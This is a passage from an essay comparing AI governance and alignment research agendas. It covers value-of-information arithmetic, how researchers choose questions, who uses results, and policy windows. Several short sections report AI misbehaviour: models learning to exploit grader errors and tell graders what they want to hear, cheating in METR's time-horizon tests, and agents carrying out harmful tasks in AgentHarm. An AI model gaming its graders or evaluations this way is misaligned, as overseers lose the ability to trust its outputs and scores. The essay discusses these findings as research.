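Accuracy also matters a great deal. If she starts at 40%, a study that is right 90% of the time is worth 17.6 points, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth 4.8. A study that is right 62.5% of the time or less is worth nothing to her. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI policymakers get far noisier evidence than necessary because researchers publish quickly under weak scientific standards. It proposes remedies that include greater statistical power, publishing negative results, and preregistration, in which researchers commit to their methods before they see the data. In the example, these would move studies from the 70% row towards the 90% row.

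### What a bidder would pay to know

How much an answer is worth depends on more than how unsure people are. Howard gave an example in a 1967 paper, in which a firm bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The firm thinks its own cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

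Learning its own cost exactly would add only 1/96 to the firm's expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling that profit. If the firm knew the rival's bid, it could bid just under it or stay out, whereas knowing its own cost would only make it adjust its bid a little. Uncertainty alone does not explain a gain 27 times as large, because the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs.

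Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, so the value of one answer depends on what else the decision-maker knows. Something similar is probably true of governance questions. For example, officials running a national AI project would get more from knowing the size of America's lead if they also knew how long the safety work would take. Rating questions one at a time, as most agendas do, cannot show how the value of one answer depends on another.

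Howard also found that a true answer can leave the firm worse off. If the firm learns its exact cost, there is a 7 in 32 chance that it will earn less than it would have without knowing it, for example because it raises its bid and loses the contract. The knowledge still helps on average, so the outcome of one decision can't show whether a piece of research was worth doing.

### How Dafoe and Karnofsky choose questions

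Dafoe's 2018 criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness involve no calculation, but they consider many of the same factors. Dafoe counted a question as more likely to be important if it informs urgent policy decisions or bears on a crucial consideration, meaning a fact or argument that could overturn a whole strategy. A question is more likely to be tractable if researchers can describe a promising, well-defined way to study it, if they can study it in isolation, or if it depends on facts they can establish. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer would not simply add to somebody's profit or power, and if it falls outside the usual interests of academic fields.

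Importance roughly corresponds to the size of the payoffs and the chance that an answer will change the choice. Tractability corresponds to how accurate a study could be, and neglectedness to the chance that nobody else would provide the answer. If a consulting firm had a 50% chance of publishing the same findings about audits in time, a researcher's study would add 5.6 points instead of 11.2.

Dafoe's criteria can conflict. Questions neglected because nobody has a profit motive to answer them are often ones that nobody powerful is waiting to act on, so officials may well ignore the answers.

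Four years later, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), which lists eleven questions and explains what people could do with an answer to each. Several of the questions concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Question | What an answer could lead people to do |
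|---|---|
| How difficult is alignment? | If very difficult, spend heavily on persuading people to coordinate. If not, speed up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely |
| Which experiments would reveal how difficult it is? | Run them, or pay for forecasts of their results |
| Which alignment result would merit a $1 billion prize? | Offer the prize |
| Which country or company should develop transformative AI first, and is sooner or later better? | Spend billions of dollars on making the better outcome likelier |
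| What would a realistic good transition to transformative AI look like? | Give AI companies and governments a vision they could endorse |
| How should funders who care about the long-run future invest? | Move tens of billions of dollars of capital |

The other five are about which alignment research newcomers could usefully join, how to compare possible long-run futures, what companies and governments should do as transformative AI gets close, which early uses of AI will matter most, and how suddenly the big changes will come.

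The question of how difficult alignment is, for example, matters a lot because the two possible answers call for opposite policies. Acting on the wrong answer could do real damage as well as waste money, so the right one is more valuable.

For Karnofsky, a question is actionable if even a well-argued best guess would free people to use money and talent that they would otherwise hold back. He mostly had in mind funders and other members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The closest of Dafoe's criteria is an urgent policy decision, which a government usually makes. Barnett and Scher also promised "actionable" questions in the title of their agenda. They marked questions covering about 40% of the projects as especially important, but most of their labels show who could start work on an item, and when. "Actionable" can therefore mean that somebody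 could act on the answer or that a researcher could soon start work on the question.

Karnofsky's questions are actionable mostly in the sense that someone could use the answers. He called them "vague, open-ended, and generally intimidating," and estimated that fewer than 20 people worked on such questions full-time across all organizations. He advised anyone interested to read a question and try to picture a day's work on it, then learn the background, and then take a day off to try it. Those who managed at least two focused hours could go on to four weeks and then to several months. He expected most people to give up before the four weeks, more of them for lack of a rare temperament than for lack of experience. The work suits people who like to build their own worldview, but he needed such people to work on somebody else's questions.

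Most of Karnofsky's list would do badly on Dafoe's test of tractability, since hardly any of it comes down to facts that someone can establish in isolation. He thought it reasonable that many researchers preferred to take a small piece, such as one historical case, but he worried less about imperfect answers than about careful reports that nobody would ever need. His example of an imperfect answer worth having was a report that used comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It covered many subquestions briefly or poorly, and other people have since written reports on those.

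The regulator's case suggests when he is right. If she starts at 40%, a study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to her. If she starts at 29% and is undecided between the two choices, the same study is worth nearly 6 points. A rough answer is most useful to people who are undecided, as many funders of AI governance were at the time.

### The argument for questions that change decisions

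Many people who write governance agendas would agree that researchers should answer questions that change decisions. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People do governance research to make things go better with AI, and not just to understand them.
2. Research makes things go better by improving decisions that somebody has the power to make.
3. An answer improves a decision only if it could have changed it.
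4. Researchers can tell in advance which answers could change a decision.
5. Researchers have limited time, so working on one question means leaving another.
6. Researchers should therefore work on questions whose answers could change decisions.

A historian or philosopher might reject the opening claim, because understanding how societies handle new technology may be worth having for its own sake. The agendas in this comparison mostly accept it. If an answer does nothing except inform a decision, it follows from the arithmetic that the answer must be able to change that decision to be worth having. The regulator who is 90% sure gains nothing from the imperfect study because she would require audits whatever the result.

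The other claims are easier to dispute. Researchers may not know which decisions are coming, people disagree about which decisions are better, and some officials have decided before they ask. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that research mainly produces answers.

### When nobody knows what the decision will be

Calculating the value of information requires knowing the options, the payoffs and the odds. The regulator knew all three, but a governance researcher may know none of them. *Value of Information*, by a graduate student in operations research, uses career choice as an example. Listing possible careers is probably harder than choosing among them, and it is hard to predict what research will find before doing any. The student thought the method was still useful for this choice, but mostly for deciding when to stop looking.

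Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, described the same trouble in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021). He had spent hundreds of hours discussing what the field should aim for in the medium term with other experienced people. They agreed on very little and disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before. He and others had done research to clear this up, but he could not say that it had made the field much clearer. Research on such questions is hard to do in a way that is probably correct, convincing and thorough enough to act on.

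This objection weakens but does not defeat the claim that researchers can tell in advance what will matter. A researcher can multiply an answer's worth by the chance that the decision will ever come up, then add up the results over many possible decisions. If there is only a 10% chance that a regulator will ever consider requiring audits, the study is worth about 1.1 points instead of 11.2. A question that bears on ten such decisions may still be worth studying. Barnett and Scher did a simple version of this when they marked which of their four scenarios each of their leading questions would help with. They marked the question about the trend in the computing power that frontier AI systems need as helpful in all four.

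Some of these answers will arrive too early or too late, though early answers at least leave researchers time to improve them. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford dissertation, is about how the value of information falls and recovers over time.

### When people want different things

The regulator's payoffs reflect a value judgement. She counts useless audits as a loss of 40 points. A trade minister who fears driving AI companies abroad might count the loss as 150, and a safety campaigner who thinks the companies can easily afford audits might count it as 5. Suppose all three give audits the same 40% chance of working.

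A perfect answer is worth 40 points to the minister because he would not require audits on present evidence. It is worth only 3 points to the campaigner because she would require them and risks little by doing so. The study that is right 80% of the time is worth 14 points to him and nothing to her. They therefore disagree about whether anyone should do the research, even though they agree on every fact. Whoever writes the agenda has to decide whose losses to count, and may do so without noticing.

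*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) asks whether value-neutral policy analysis is possible, and presents an AI-powered tool meant to bring out the value judgements in policies so that people can contest them. Such a tool could show the minister and the campaigner that they are arguing about 150 and 5 rather than about audits, though not which number is right.

Karnofsky was more hopeful, and included the comparison of long-run outcomes among his questions. He complained that people usually treated it only as a clash of ethical systems. He hoped someone could find a set of valuations from which people with different values would all gain, as traders do from an exchange. If so, disagreement about values would become another subject to study. That may work among people who enjoy philosophy and trust one another, as his readers often do, but it is harder to imagine between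 a ministry and a company it is about to regulate.

### When the decision is already made

Officials sometimes ask for research to defend a choice they have already made. If the official in the example did this, the chance of her acting on an unfavorable result would be zero, so the study would have no value for her decision.

An answer can be worse than useless to other people. Suppose audits don't work, but a ministry that wants them commissions four independent studies, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that at least one wrongly favors audits is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the ministry publishes only the favorable studies, legislators will more often than not see evidence for a policy that fails. *Reproducibility* recommends that AI researchers preregister studies and publish negative results, which would make such selective publication harder.

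But the same study might change someone else's decision. A legislature may be undecided even when the ministry is not, and a judge may later have to rule on whether the audits are reasonable. However officials tend to use research, researchers can look for a decision-maker who has not yet decided. The objection is therefore a reason to name the decision-maker carefully, which the argument already requires.

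### Dafoe's reply

In 2020 Dafoe rejected the assumption that governance research helps mainly by supplying answers. He began with what he called an asset-decision model. In this model, someone, perhaps a chief executive, general, diplomat, activist or head of state, will at some point make decisions that matter a great deal for how AI turns out. Research done beforehand provides assets that help these people decide well. The assets include answers, in the form of technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

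Dafoe then contrasted two views of why to fund research. On the product model, funders pay for answers to specific important questions. This suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, which was his example. He thought the product model was popular partly because researchers have to tell funders a concrete story about what their work will achieve, and because their careers depend on what they publish.

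On the field-building model, most of the value of AI governance research comes from its effects on researchers and their field. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value lies in assets other than the research product. The work brings in experts from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent, and gives authority to people with thoughtful views on the long-term risks. It also enlarges the network, so the field can take in more junior people, train them and find them jobs.

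Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, though people would learn from trying to write one. He compared it with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have foreseen, such as espionage, allied agreements and personalities. In Dafoe's telling, the most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the field needs experts on many subjects who can adapt to events and whom the people in power already trust.

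He thought most researchers should still concentrate on good research products such as papers, since that is how they become competent and earn respect. Similarly, governments choose basic science projects for their scientific merit but justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses that come out of it.

The regulator's case shows how he could be right. She acts on research a quarter of the time, which makes the study worth 2.8 points. If a trusted adviser got her to act on it half the time, the study would be worth 5.6 points. Over ten similar decisions, the adviser would add 28 points, more than a perfect answer to any one of them would add even if she always acted on it.

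The 80% is still a judgement, and Dafoe gave no calculation or data for it. He led a research center that trained people in AI governance, so he knew the work well, but he also had reasons to think highly of training. Someone could test the estimate by following a sample of papers and researchers for ten years and asking officials which ones had affected their decisions. Even then it would be hard to divide the credit, since an official may trust an adviser because of a paper the official never read.

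Dafoe also expected the share to change. He wrote that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clear and urgent and requires a written solution, with drafting a constitution as the extreme case. If so, his estimate may be too high for some current work. For example, MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement and needs specific answers about what inspectors can detect.

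Karnofsky partly disagreed. He called it a misconception that enough people were already thinking about the big questions and that the field mainly needed money, power or connections. He thought these were worth building up, but expected people to find few good uses for them until somebody had better answers. His colleague Muehlhauser took a middle position, suggesting that people build credibility over years of service while continuing to study what to do with it. He wanted them to be ready for a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years when the most important decisions would be made.

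Dafoe and Karnofsky differ mostly on whether good answers can come early. A field full of well-connected people without answers wastes its opportunities if good answers can come early, but such people are the best preparation available if answers can't. Muehlhauser reported that years of work had produced little clarity, which favors Dafoe, but he also named research that had helped him, including forecasts of AI progress and studies of the computer chip supply chain.

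### Whether the same holds for alignment research

Dafoe thought the product matters more in AI safety research than in governance research, but still accounts for less than half of the value. This was also a guess, and he did not explain it, but there are reasons to expect a difference between the fields.

An answer helps the regulator choose between the options she has, while a solution gives her a better option. If engineers invent a model-testing method that raises the chance that audits work from 40% to 60%, requiring audits is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 = 44 points instead of 16. The invention is therefore worth 28 points, compared with 24 for knowing for certain whether the old audits work, and she benefits from it even if she doesn't change her mind. If she starts out 90% confident that audits work, perfect knowledge adds 4 points and a method that makes audits certain to work adds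 14.

This helps explain why alignment researchers can worry less about who will use their results. A safer training method looks useful whether a company or a government ends up in charge. Funders have acted as if they saw this difference between the fields. Open Philanthropy found few medium-term goals it thought clearly worth pursuing, but Muehlhauser listed particular lines of alignment research among them.

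This advantage depends on somebody adopting the invention. If only one auditor in four does so, its 28 points fall to about 7. An AI company can ignore a safe training method that makes its models slower or more expensive, just as a minister can ignore a report. There may also be no agreed product to work towards. Karnofsky believed that funders would be excited to offer $1 billion for the right alignment result, but nobody had worked out what that result should be, and he expected that writing the prize rules would take a lot of hard thinking.

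Alignment also needs a research field, since repairing the theorem about debate took outside researchers with the right training. Anyone who can follow the repaired proof can now use it. Dafoe, by contrast, said he had learned a great deal about the international control of AI but found it hard to put most of it in writing. A government that wants to use that knowledge has to consult him or someone he has taught.

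## Who the agendas are written for

A research agenda has three audiences: the people who take up the work, the people who pay for it, and the people who use the results. They are easy to tell apart in the Economic Futures Research Fund. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits do the work, and Anthropic pays, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million. Workers, firms and governments are supposed to use the findings. Anthropic does not consider proposals from individuals applying on their own behalf, so a paralegal who loses her job to AI could not apply on her own to do the research, though she might benefit from it.

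Alignment and governance agendas are written for much the same researchers, who take up the work, and much the same companies, governments and philanthropists, who pay for it. They differ more in their third audience, the people who use the results. Alignment results usually go to people who build AI systems and can read the paper and try the method. The people who use governance results usually have many duties besides AI and may never have trained a model.

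### Two agendas from one company

Anthropic has published an agenda of each kind, so comparing the two avoids some of the differences in outlook between organizations. Its Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in 2025. The team often met AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks but did not know what technical research they could do now that would help AI developers make future systems safe. Team members wrote up the problems they thought important, and the team published them as a "tasting menu."

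The Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to study AI's effects on the world, published its research questions in May 2026. Anthropic wrote that the findings should help outside organizations, governments and the public make better decisions about AI development. It staffed the institute with engineers, economists and social scientists, and hired a fellow at Yale Law School to lead the institute's work on AI and the rule of law.

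| | Alignment Science list | Anthropic Institute agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Stated users | AI developers | Outside organizations, governments, the public and Anthropic itself |
| How to join in | Choose a problem and start, without support from the team | Apply for a funded four-month fellowship with a mentor, or send feedback |
| Disciplines | Mostly machine learning | Machine learning, economics, social science and law |
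| Promised outputs | None | More detailed and frequent data on AI use and jobs, research on where society most needs protection, and reports on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work |

The Alignment Science team promised no outputs because it was mostly describing work that it would like other people to do.

The difference in users also affects the questions. In the scalable oversight part of its list, the team considers a developer who trains a model with a signal R, such as scores from human graders. The developer would prefer R*, the scores a perfect grader would give, but nobody has those. Suppose the graders give 9 out of 10 to a confident wrong answer and 7 to a hesitant right one, while a perfect grader would give them 2 and 8. Training on R then pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A model that can predict the gap between the two scores, R − R*, can learn to look for answers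 that exploit it. The team compares this to a student who knows the right answer but gives a less intelligent teacher the one that will earn a good grade.

The team suggests having AI assistants help the graders produce a better signal, R′, and then repeating the process. Researchers could also train a strong model on a weak model's judgements and see whether it copies the mistakes or does better, as an earlier experiment did with GPT-4 and GPT-2. A third option is to train a model only on easy problems, where researchers trust the grades, and test it on hard ones. A developer could use a better R′ in the next training run, but a legislator would have no direct use or need for it.

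The Anthropic Institute, by contrast, asks whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. It also asks whether the public would clearly benefit. Engineers could help find a way to slow adoption in accounting, for example, but they have no special authority to decide whether accountants should get more time to adjust. The likely users of an answer are ministers and company executives, who would need to understand it without an economics degree.

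### How a company's interests affect its questions

The Anthropic Institute also intends to shape Anthropic's own decisions. Its work might lead the company to publish data it would otherwise keep private, or to release a model differently. Anthropic expects the work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped develop the agenda and whose mission is to make sure the company acts for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic writes the questions, pays for much of the research, supplies much of the data, and uses some of the answers.

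A company has good reasons to do this. Outsiders cannot easily see how much AI is speeding up AI research inside a company, and the institute has promised to report candidly on what it learns. It has also promised to talk with workers who face displacement and to let their views influence what it studies. Anthropic has a separate Public Policy team for subjects where the company already has a position, such as export controls.

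But a company gains from some answers and loses from others, which can affect the questions it asks even if every published result is honest. Some of the institute's questions are uncomfortable for an AI company, such as how to redistribute the gains from AI, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research faster and faster. However, the institute does not ask whether AI companies have enough incentive to measure and reduce the risks they create, a question that the British government's science department, DSIT (2024), did ask. It also does not ask whether governments should halt the development of more powerful systems, which Barnett and Scher treated as the leading option.

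These omissions are weak evidence of bias. The institute may simply prefer questions that its inside information helps it answer, and few people would trust a company's assessment of its own incentives. Still, the omissions give legislators a reason not to take all their questions from a company they may have to regulate. A better test of the institute's independence will be whether it publishes findings that hurt Anthropic's sales or support a rule the company opposes.

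### Writing for people who are not specialists

In his 1979 article *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization*, the social scientist Nathan Caplan drew on interviews with 204 senior American officials to try to explain why officials so often fail to use research. According to the theory, researchers and policymakers belong to separate communities with different values, rewards and languages.

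Anthropic's alignment researchers use "oversight" to mean the process that scores a model's outputs during training, while a member of Congress uses it to mean hearings and inspectors. If a researcher told a committee that oversight fails when the overseers make systematic errors, its members might think of incompetent inspectors. It would be clearer to say that an AI system can learn to tell its graders what they want to hear, and that this will not be visible in its grades. That explanation doesn't cover how often this happens or in which systems, so the researcher has to be ready for those questions.

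Journal reviewers may praise a researcher for stating every reservation, whereas a minister may blame an adviser for not giving a clear recommendation. Non-specialists also have little time, so what they read has to be short. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) briefs Congress on job training and similar programs. It notes that the laws behind these programs do not explicitly mention AI, although the department has recently started using AI to administer them. Legislators can act on this information by changing the laws.

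Shortening a result can also distort it. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, so a brief that gave only one number would mislead its readers. One more sentence could give the range and explain that cheating caused it, which would probably be more useful to a legislator than any single estimate.

Readers who cannot check a result have to decide whether to trust the people who produced it. Under *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), a set of rules from OMB, the White House budget office, agencies' evaluations must be seen as objective so that the public will accept the findings, and evaluators should describe their methods before they begin. When agencies first draw up their research questions in a presidential term, they must consult the public, state and local governments, and outside researchers. People who had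 a say in the question may be more willing to accept an answer they dislike, although consulting them does not make the finding more accurate.

Finally, officials can only use an answer if they can get enough other people to agree to it. An engineering team can adopt a better training method on its own, but a law requiring licenses for large training runs needs a legislative majority and has to survive in court. A governance researcher who recommends licensing therefore has to think about who would oppose it and what compromise would still work. But if researchers study only what today's officials would accept, nobody will have examined the alternatives when opinion changes.

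### Seven ways to use research

Officials also use research in more ways than agendas usually suggest. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use evaluations, described seven in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). A finding about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can illustrate all seven. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Leading models carried out these tasks surprisingly often, even without a trick to get around their safeguards. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

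| Weiss's name for the use | What someone might do with the finding |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A developer reads the paper and builds a filter that nobody had asked for |
| Problem-solving | A regulator who has to decide whether banks may use agents orders the test and follows the result |
| Interactive | The regulator weighs the result alongside what banks, police and consumers tell her |
| Political | A legislator who already wanted a ban quotes the paper in a speech |
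| Tactical | A minister under pressure to act replies that government scientists are studying the matter |
| Enlightenment | Officials who never read the paper come to assume that a model that is safe in conversation may be unsafe as an agent |
| Research as part of a society's intellectual life | Public worry about agents attracts money for research, which then changes what the public worries about |

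Alignment agendas mostly rely on what Weiss called the knowledge-driven use of research, in which someone discovers a method and developers apply it because it works. Governance agendas ask decision-relevant questions and tend to promise the problem-solving use, in which research informs a specific decision. Weiss thought that this seldom happened as people imagined, and that social science probably reached policymakers most often through enlightenment, the gradual spread of its ideas.

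One question on DSIT's list, how to apply "defence in depth" to the risks from AI, may be an example of enlightenment. The term comes from safety engineering and means using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. By 2024 British officials were using it in their own questions, perhaps without being able to name a study that had persuaded them.

If Weiss was right, a governance agenda should leave some room for concepts and general explanations that don't inform any particular decision. Dafoe's field-building model also supports this, because it counts advisers and a shared understanding among the benefits of research. But Weiss warned that bad ideas spread the same way good ones do. For example, METR's research might influence an official only through a vague memory that AI can now do 270 hours of work on its own.

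### Questions that governments write

Governance researchers can sometimes look up what officials want to know, because some governments publish their questions. British departments call their lists Areas of Research Interest. *From research questions to evidence infrastructure* (Crick, 2026) describes them as an important way for departments to tell researchers what evidence they need. DSIT's 2024 list has about 40 questions on AI, mostly to help with work due in the following two to five years. The questions cover jobs, economic growth, other effects on society, Britain's strengths, public services, and the risks from AI.

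The departments that will use the research do not always fund it. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026) wants evidence on how AI can raise productivity and better methods for measuring AI's impact. It offers no research funding with its list, but it may write letters of support for researchers applying for grants elsewhere. DCMS, the culture department, is interested in AI's social and cultural effects, including questions of trust and responsibility.

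The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires large American agencies to publish a learning agenda, a plan for answering policy questions, as part of their strategic plans. *FAQs and Definitions*, a federal web page, explained that these questions show where agencies most need evidence for their decisions. The government has since closed the website, and the Data Foundation, a nonprofit, now keeps a public archive of agencies' agendas.

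The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the requirements stricter from fiscal year 2027. Each agency chooses three to five priority questions and ties each one to a priority of the administration or the agency head. It must explain how it will use the evidence, and it must expect to finish the research within 12 months. OMB must approve the questions. Questions that follow these rules will have a named decision-maker and a stated use, which is close to what governance researchers mean by "decision-relevant".

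Many of the questions that AI governance researchers care about would not fit in a federal agency's one-year evidence plan. The U.S. Department of Labor's *DOL Evidence Plan FY2027* has five priority questions, none of them about AI. The plan mentions AI only because an executive order on AI education is one reason for studying apprenticeships. Another of the five questions is how long labor unions spend filling in three annual report forms. The department can answer this in a year. Its existing estimates are more than 20 years old, and it can use new ones to decide what information to require from unions. It would be much harder to find out in a year how AI will change employment, although the Office of Management and Budget lets agencies start with one part of a larger question.

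The department is nevertheless interested in AI. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in June that the department was preparing an AI workforce hub to publish data on how AI is changing jobs. Its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said that companies held data with early signs of economic change and that many had never shared it with the government in this way. DSIT had asked in 2024 for "rapid indicators" of AI's effect on the labor market. The Anthropic Institute now promises more frequent data on much the same subject, so a company and two governments independently want the same kind of data.

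Researchers and officials word similar questions differently. DSIT asked how best to keep stress-testing the UK's playbooks for risks that turn into crises. The Anthropic Institute asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what exercise would really test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments.

DSIT's question is easier to act on than the institute's. The playbooks already exist, somebody in government is responsible for them, and an answer could be a schedule of exercises with rules for updating the playbooks afterwards. The institute's question involves people who have no authority over one another, and nobody has clear authority to call the exercise or to make a company change its plans after a bad result. But the institute names a danger that existing playbooks may not cover, and officials who test only those playbooks could end up well prepared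 for the wrong crises. A researcher could combine the two by writing an intelligence explosion scenario for DSIT to run through its existing exercises.

Officials also build their own preferences into their questions. DSIT asked how to ensure that public attitudes to AI are positive, which assumes that they should be. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Learning about GSA employees’ GenAI usage and support needs* examined a chatbot for staff at the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government. It found that 35% of employees used the chatbot at least once in its first five weeks, and that their training needs depended on how much they used it. The study supported an executive order to speed up federal use of AI. Its results could help the agency train its staff, but it was not designed to find out whether the agency should have adopted the chatbot.

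### When the government does the research

One of the main purposes of the UK's AI Security Institute is to inform governments, so the state both writes and uses its agenda. The institute's staff share findings with national security agencies and with policymakers in Britain and abroad. They also turn findings into standards and test companies' models so that developers can fix weaknesses.

One study can serve both officials and engineers. The institute and its government partners tested whether models help criminals by writing requests for advice on crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, ran it on various models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A developer can use the results to find gaps in a model's training. The institute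 also plans to share such results with government partners, who could use them to decide where to concentrate police resources. The tests covered only single text requests and measured whether the models complied, so they give little evidence of how much a real criminal would gain.

The institute has brought Caplan's two communities into one government by hiring technical experts from companies and universities. This makes it easier to translate between them, though a minister still has to understand what the experts tell her. It also changes the purpose of publishing an agenda, because officials who need the results can ask for them directly. The public version is largely for researchers who might help and funders who might pay, and the institute wrote that it wanted to encourage both.

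Having the state in both roles has drawbacks. The institute cannot publish all of its methods and aims, and it leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, where the same knowledge can help both researchers and people who want to misuse it, so outsiders cannot fully judge its priorities. The British government also hopes that AI will drive economic growth, and it might prefer research that supports adoption. The published agenda gives little sign of this, since it includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labor market and the risk that people will rely too much on AI.

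### Boards and regulators also judge alignment

Non-technical people arguably need to use alignment research too. A company's board may have to approve a model's release, and a regulator may have to judge the company's claim that the model is safe. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledged this when they wrote that their questions about measuring alignment, many of them still vague, "might critically bear on future deployment decisions."

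The AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case shows what such a user would face. A hypothetical company wants to use an AI agent internally and has to show that the agent will not leak sensitive information. Its argument depends on a test in which a red team, a group of experts playing the attacker, tries to make the agent steal data. The company must defend three claims: that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company estimated the remaining risk cautiously. A board member could understand all three claims but would probably not know whether the red team had tried hard enough, so she would have to rely on someone else's judgement, as a minister does with a report on AI and jobs.

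The objection is therefore right about safety cases and tests that inform a release. Researchers who produce them need to explain their results to non-specialists and earn their trust, just as governance researchers do. The objection applies much less to methods for training models. If an engineer finds a better training signal and uses it, the model improves even if nobody on the board has heard of it. A study of how to monitor chips under a treaty has no such effect until someone in government acts on it. If regulators start to require safety cases, more alignment researchers will have to write for people who cannot check their work.

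## Policy windows and technical deadlines

Even a legislator who trusts a piece of research can usually act on it only at certain times. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists invent proposals and argue about them, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

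A policy window is a limited period in which legislators or officials are unusually likely to adopt a proposal. In Kingdon's account, a window opens when three streams meet, so that people see a problem, specialists have a proposal, and politicians have a reason to act. Somebody usually has to join the streams. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that many of them had a proposal first and then waited for a problem to attach it to. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal, and others follow an unforeseen accident. A window closes when press attention fades, the legislative session ends, or officials feel that they have done enough.

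Governance researchers mostly work in the policy stream. They can improve a proposal and persuade other specialists that it is sound, but they have little influence over accidents and elections.

### Windows and deadlines

A technical deadline is the date when a dangerous capability arrives. Forecasters disagree about such dates, but no parliamentary timetable sets them.

In a fictional example, a software fault blacks out a country's capital for two days in January. A parliamentary committee starts work on a bill on electricity grid security, which it has to finish before the session ends on 31 March. Meanwhile, engineers expect that in about 18 months AI systems will be able to find and exploit weaknesses in the grid's control software without human help.

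A researcher wants the bill to make grid operators test their software against AI attackers. She needs nine months to find out which tests work, so if she starts in January she will finish in October, long after the policy window has closed. She will still finish nine months before the technical deadline, and any operator who reads her study can start testing immediately. But operators who don't want to pay for the tests can ignore her study until another policy window opens.

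Research can also meet the policy window but miss the technical deadline. Suppose she had finished the study a year earlier, and parliament had put her tests into the bill but given operators three years to comply. Operators who used all that time would leave the grid exposed for about 20 months after the AI systems became able to attack it.

Unlike a technical deadline, a policy window can come again, since another blackout would bring parliament back to the subject. Once the technical deadline passes, AI systems will be able to attack the country's grid, and the country can only try to limit the damage. The first successful attack would probably open a very wide policy window, but the deadline would already have passed.

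### The chance of meeting a window

Suppose that policy windows for a subject open at random, once every two years on average. If a piece of work stays valid for *t* years, the chance that at least one window opens in that time is 1 − exp(−*t*/2). That chance is about 22% for work that stays valid for six months, 63% for two years, and 92% for five years.

How long research stays useful depends on its subject. A ranking of AI models by how often they refuse to help criminals may be out of date as soon as companies release new models, whereas rules that keep auditors independent of their clients might be useful for decades.

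Researchers can also keep old work up to date. Suppose a study takes nine months to write and is valid for six, and each one-month update keeps it valid for another six. Three updates would keep it valid for two years and raise its chance of meeting a window from 22% to 63%. Three months of updating would add about 41 percentage points, while a new nine-month study on a different subject would have only a 22% chance of meeting a window of its own. A researcher who wants to influence policy might do better to maintain a few good studies than to keep starting new ones.

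If a policy window stays open for three months, a nine-month study has to begin at least six months before it opens, when nobody yet knows the window is coming.

Policy windows do not open entirely at random. Legislators who have just passed a law may not return to the subject for years, while one accident can open windows in several countries at once. Researchers can also predict some windows, such as those at the end of a legislative session. Even a proposal that is ready when a window opens still has to compete with others.

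### From regulatory markets to a bill

One proposal took almost seven years to go from a research paper to a law. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released as a preprint in December 2019, suggested that governments license private organizations to regulate AI companies. At the time, Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield was a professor in Toronto who also advised the company.

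In their scheme, a government decides what regulation should achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators invent ways to achieve it and get a license by showing that their methods work. AI companies must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which and can switch. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that is too lenient with its customers.

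Clark and Hadfield wanted a market of private regulators because governments could not match the industry's money or engineers. They noted that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. If private regulators could make a profit, they might attract some of the talent in AI companies.

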